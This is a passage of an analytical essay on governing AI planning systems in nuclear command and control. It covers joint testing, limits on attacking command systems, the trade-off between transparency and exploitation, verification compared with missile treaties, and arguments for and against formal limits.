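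Some groundwork exists. Saltini's project brought together experts from all five NPT nuclear powers for two tabletop exercises about a crisis in which one state believes its adversary has put AI into NC3. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, opened a centre on AI and security in 2026 with funding from the same five governments, and could act as host.

In a joint test, either side could bring a less aggressive planner than the one it uses, or update the real one the next day. Even if 50 test crises all ended without runaway escalation, the true rate of runaway escalation could still be nearly 6 per cent, since a rate that high would produce 50 such results in a row about one time in twenty. Joint tests would be most useful for finding faults that neither side wants, such as two planners that both treat a cancelled exercise as a sign of war.

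### Leaving the rival's command system alone

RAND warns that a state may be tempted to act first if it doubts that its command system and retaliatory forces would survive an attack. An agreement not to attack nuclear command systems would remove part of that doubt. Both sides have an interest in such an agreement, because a government that has lost contact with its missile crews can't order them to hold fire.

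There are serious objections to banning such attacks. American war plans include them, and because conventional and nuclear forces share equipment, a strict ban would also protect much conventional military hardware. Hacking a network to spy on it may also look like preparation to disable it.

A state can still gain by keeping to the limit alone. Destroying the communications centre that South's planner proposed as a target might be worth 30 to South in the conventional war. If there is a 5 per cent chance that North takes the attack for a first strike and responds with nuclear weapons, a loss of 1,000 to South, the attack's expected value is 0.95 × 30 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −21.5. South does better to leave the centre alone, whatever North has promised, unless the chance is below about 3 per cent. South's developers could put that calculation into their planner without consulting anyone, although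 they would still have to guess the probability of a nuclear response.

### The transparency dilemma

Hotlines, tests and published policies all require a state to reveal something about its planner, and that creates a dilemma:

1. Each planner relies on a model of the other side, and errors in that model lead to dangerous advice.
2. A state can correct its rival's errors by explaining how its own planner interprets particular moves and responds to them.
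3. The same explanation helps the rival find moves that fool the planner or push it into recommending a retreat.
4. The rival can't check the explanation and knows that the state has reasons to lie.
5. Each side therefore pays for openness and gets little back, so both stay silent, even if both would be safer if both were open.

The first two premises are sound. In the first example, North's planner favoured dispersal only because it lacked the information that South's planner would recommend an alert six times in ten. If South had told North this and North had believed it, the trucks would have stayed in the garrison.

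North would have had trouble believing it, as the fourth premise implies. Even if South's planner would recommend an alert only one time in ten, South would want North to think the figure was six in ten, because that discourages dispersal.

The conclusion depends on the third premise, and on how much a state loses to exploitation. Suppose each side loses 6 per crisis to misreading. Each side that explains its planner reduces both sides' losses by 2, but it also loses 3 to exploitation, from which its rival gains 1. If neither explains, each loses 6. If both explain, each loses 4. If only one does, it loses 7 and its silent rival loses 3. Each side therefore does better by staying silent, whatever the other does. But if a state reveals only things that are hard to exploit, and so loses only 1 to exploitation, explaining alone reduces its total loss from 6 to 5. It should then explain even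 if its rival never does.

Disclosing the level of threat at which its planner advises retreat is dangerous for a state, but disclosing which costly signals the planner recognises is much safer. If North announces that its planner treats withdrawing bombers to distant bases as reassuring, a peaceful South learns how to calm North. An aggressive South learns this too, but can exploit it only by moving its bombers out of range. North can also safely disclose that its planner has the dates of South's annual exercises, because South would want the planner to have them anyway.

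### Missiles and software

Negotiators of missile treaties faced the same tension between openness and secrecy, and largely resolved it. Under New START, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' design. An AI planner has no equivalent of the cover, because inspectors would need to learn how it reacts, and a rival could exploit that knowledge.

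| | Missiles | AI planner |
|---|---|---|
| Can satellites see it? | Yes, for silos and for submarines in port | No, it runs on ordinary computers |
| How long does it take to change? | Years to build | Minutes to install a new version |
| What does an inspection give away? | The number of warheads, with the design hidden | How the planner reacts |
| Can a state hide a second one? | With difficulty, since it needs factories and crews | Easily, on a portable drive |

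Cryptography solves a small part of the problem. After a joint test, each side could record a hash of the planner's software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. Inspectors could later use the hash to confirm that the tested planner was unchanged, but not that the president's staff were using it. Counting data centres would not help much either, because a state needs enormous computing power to train a leading model but far less to run one.

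Even verification of physical objects still needs work. The General Assembly has created a group of 21 experts on verifying nuclear disarmament, which will meet from January 2027 to September 2029. Its topics range from dismantling warheads to checking that a state's first declaration is complete, and all concern objects, materials or places.

### Rules that need no inspectors

Satellites can see the actions states take on their planners' advice, so limiting those actions instead of the software can avoid much of the difficulty. North and South could agree, for example, that neither will respond to an increase in the other's readiness with an increase more than four-fifths as large. The product of the coefficients could then be at most 0.64, whatever the two planners advise. The hardest part would be agreeing how many units of readiness a dispersed truck or a fuelled bomber counts as. With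 a third nuclear rival, the limit would have to be below one half.

Other measures last because a state gains little by cheating on them. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. A state that launches a test without notice mainly endangers itself, since its rival may mistake the test for an attack. For the same reason, a government has little to gain from neglecting a hotline or telling its AI planner to ignore the rival's reassuring signals. Kimball also wants nuclear powers to give up postures that call for prompt retaliation. A state with quiet submarines can do this even if its rival does not, and gains time to check a warning, but a state that relies on missiles carried by exposed trucks cannot do it safely.

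Limits are harder to enforce when they stop a state from doing something it wants to do. Each side would have a reason to cheat on a moratorium on useful software, or on a ban on attacking command systems that its war plans target. Such agreements would need verification that nobody yet knows how to provide.

### The case against formal limits

Some of the opposition is political. At a Security Council meeting in September 2026, the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while the Chinese representative called for restrictions. The more interesting objections apply whichever government makes them.

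Wehsener and colleagues doubt that states will sign limits on a technology whose military benefits and risks they can't yet estimate. It is also unclear whether rules should cover the technology or its uses. A rule written in 2023 about large language models might not apply to a new kind of planner, and a rule about "decision support" might be so broad that it covers spreadsheets. A limit that nobody can check would also favour the more secretive government, because journalists and legislators in a more open country might expose violations there.

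Formal limits could also block safer systems. Messmer thinks AI in early warning could give leaders more time to decide, so a broad moratorium might preserve false alarms that software could have removed. Vague promises are also risky, because a government that trusts its rival's pledge of human control may make less effort to find out what the rival's planning system does. Scharre and Depp, who called for a pledge of human control, told War on the Rocks that the 2024 statement was "a valuable first step" and that much work remained.

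These arguments are strong against a treaty that bans particular models but weak against hotlines, launch notices or limits on alerts, which don't depend on what software either side runs. RAND judges that shared research, joint experiments and crisis channels are more feasible than binding treaties, and wants them to start early, before technologies and practices become entrenched.
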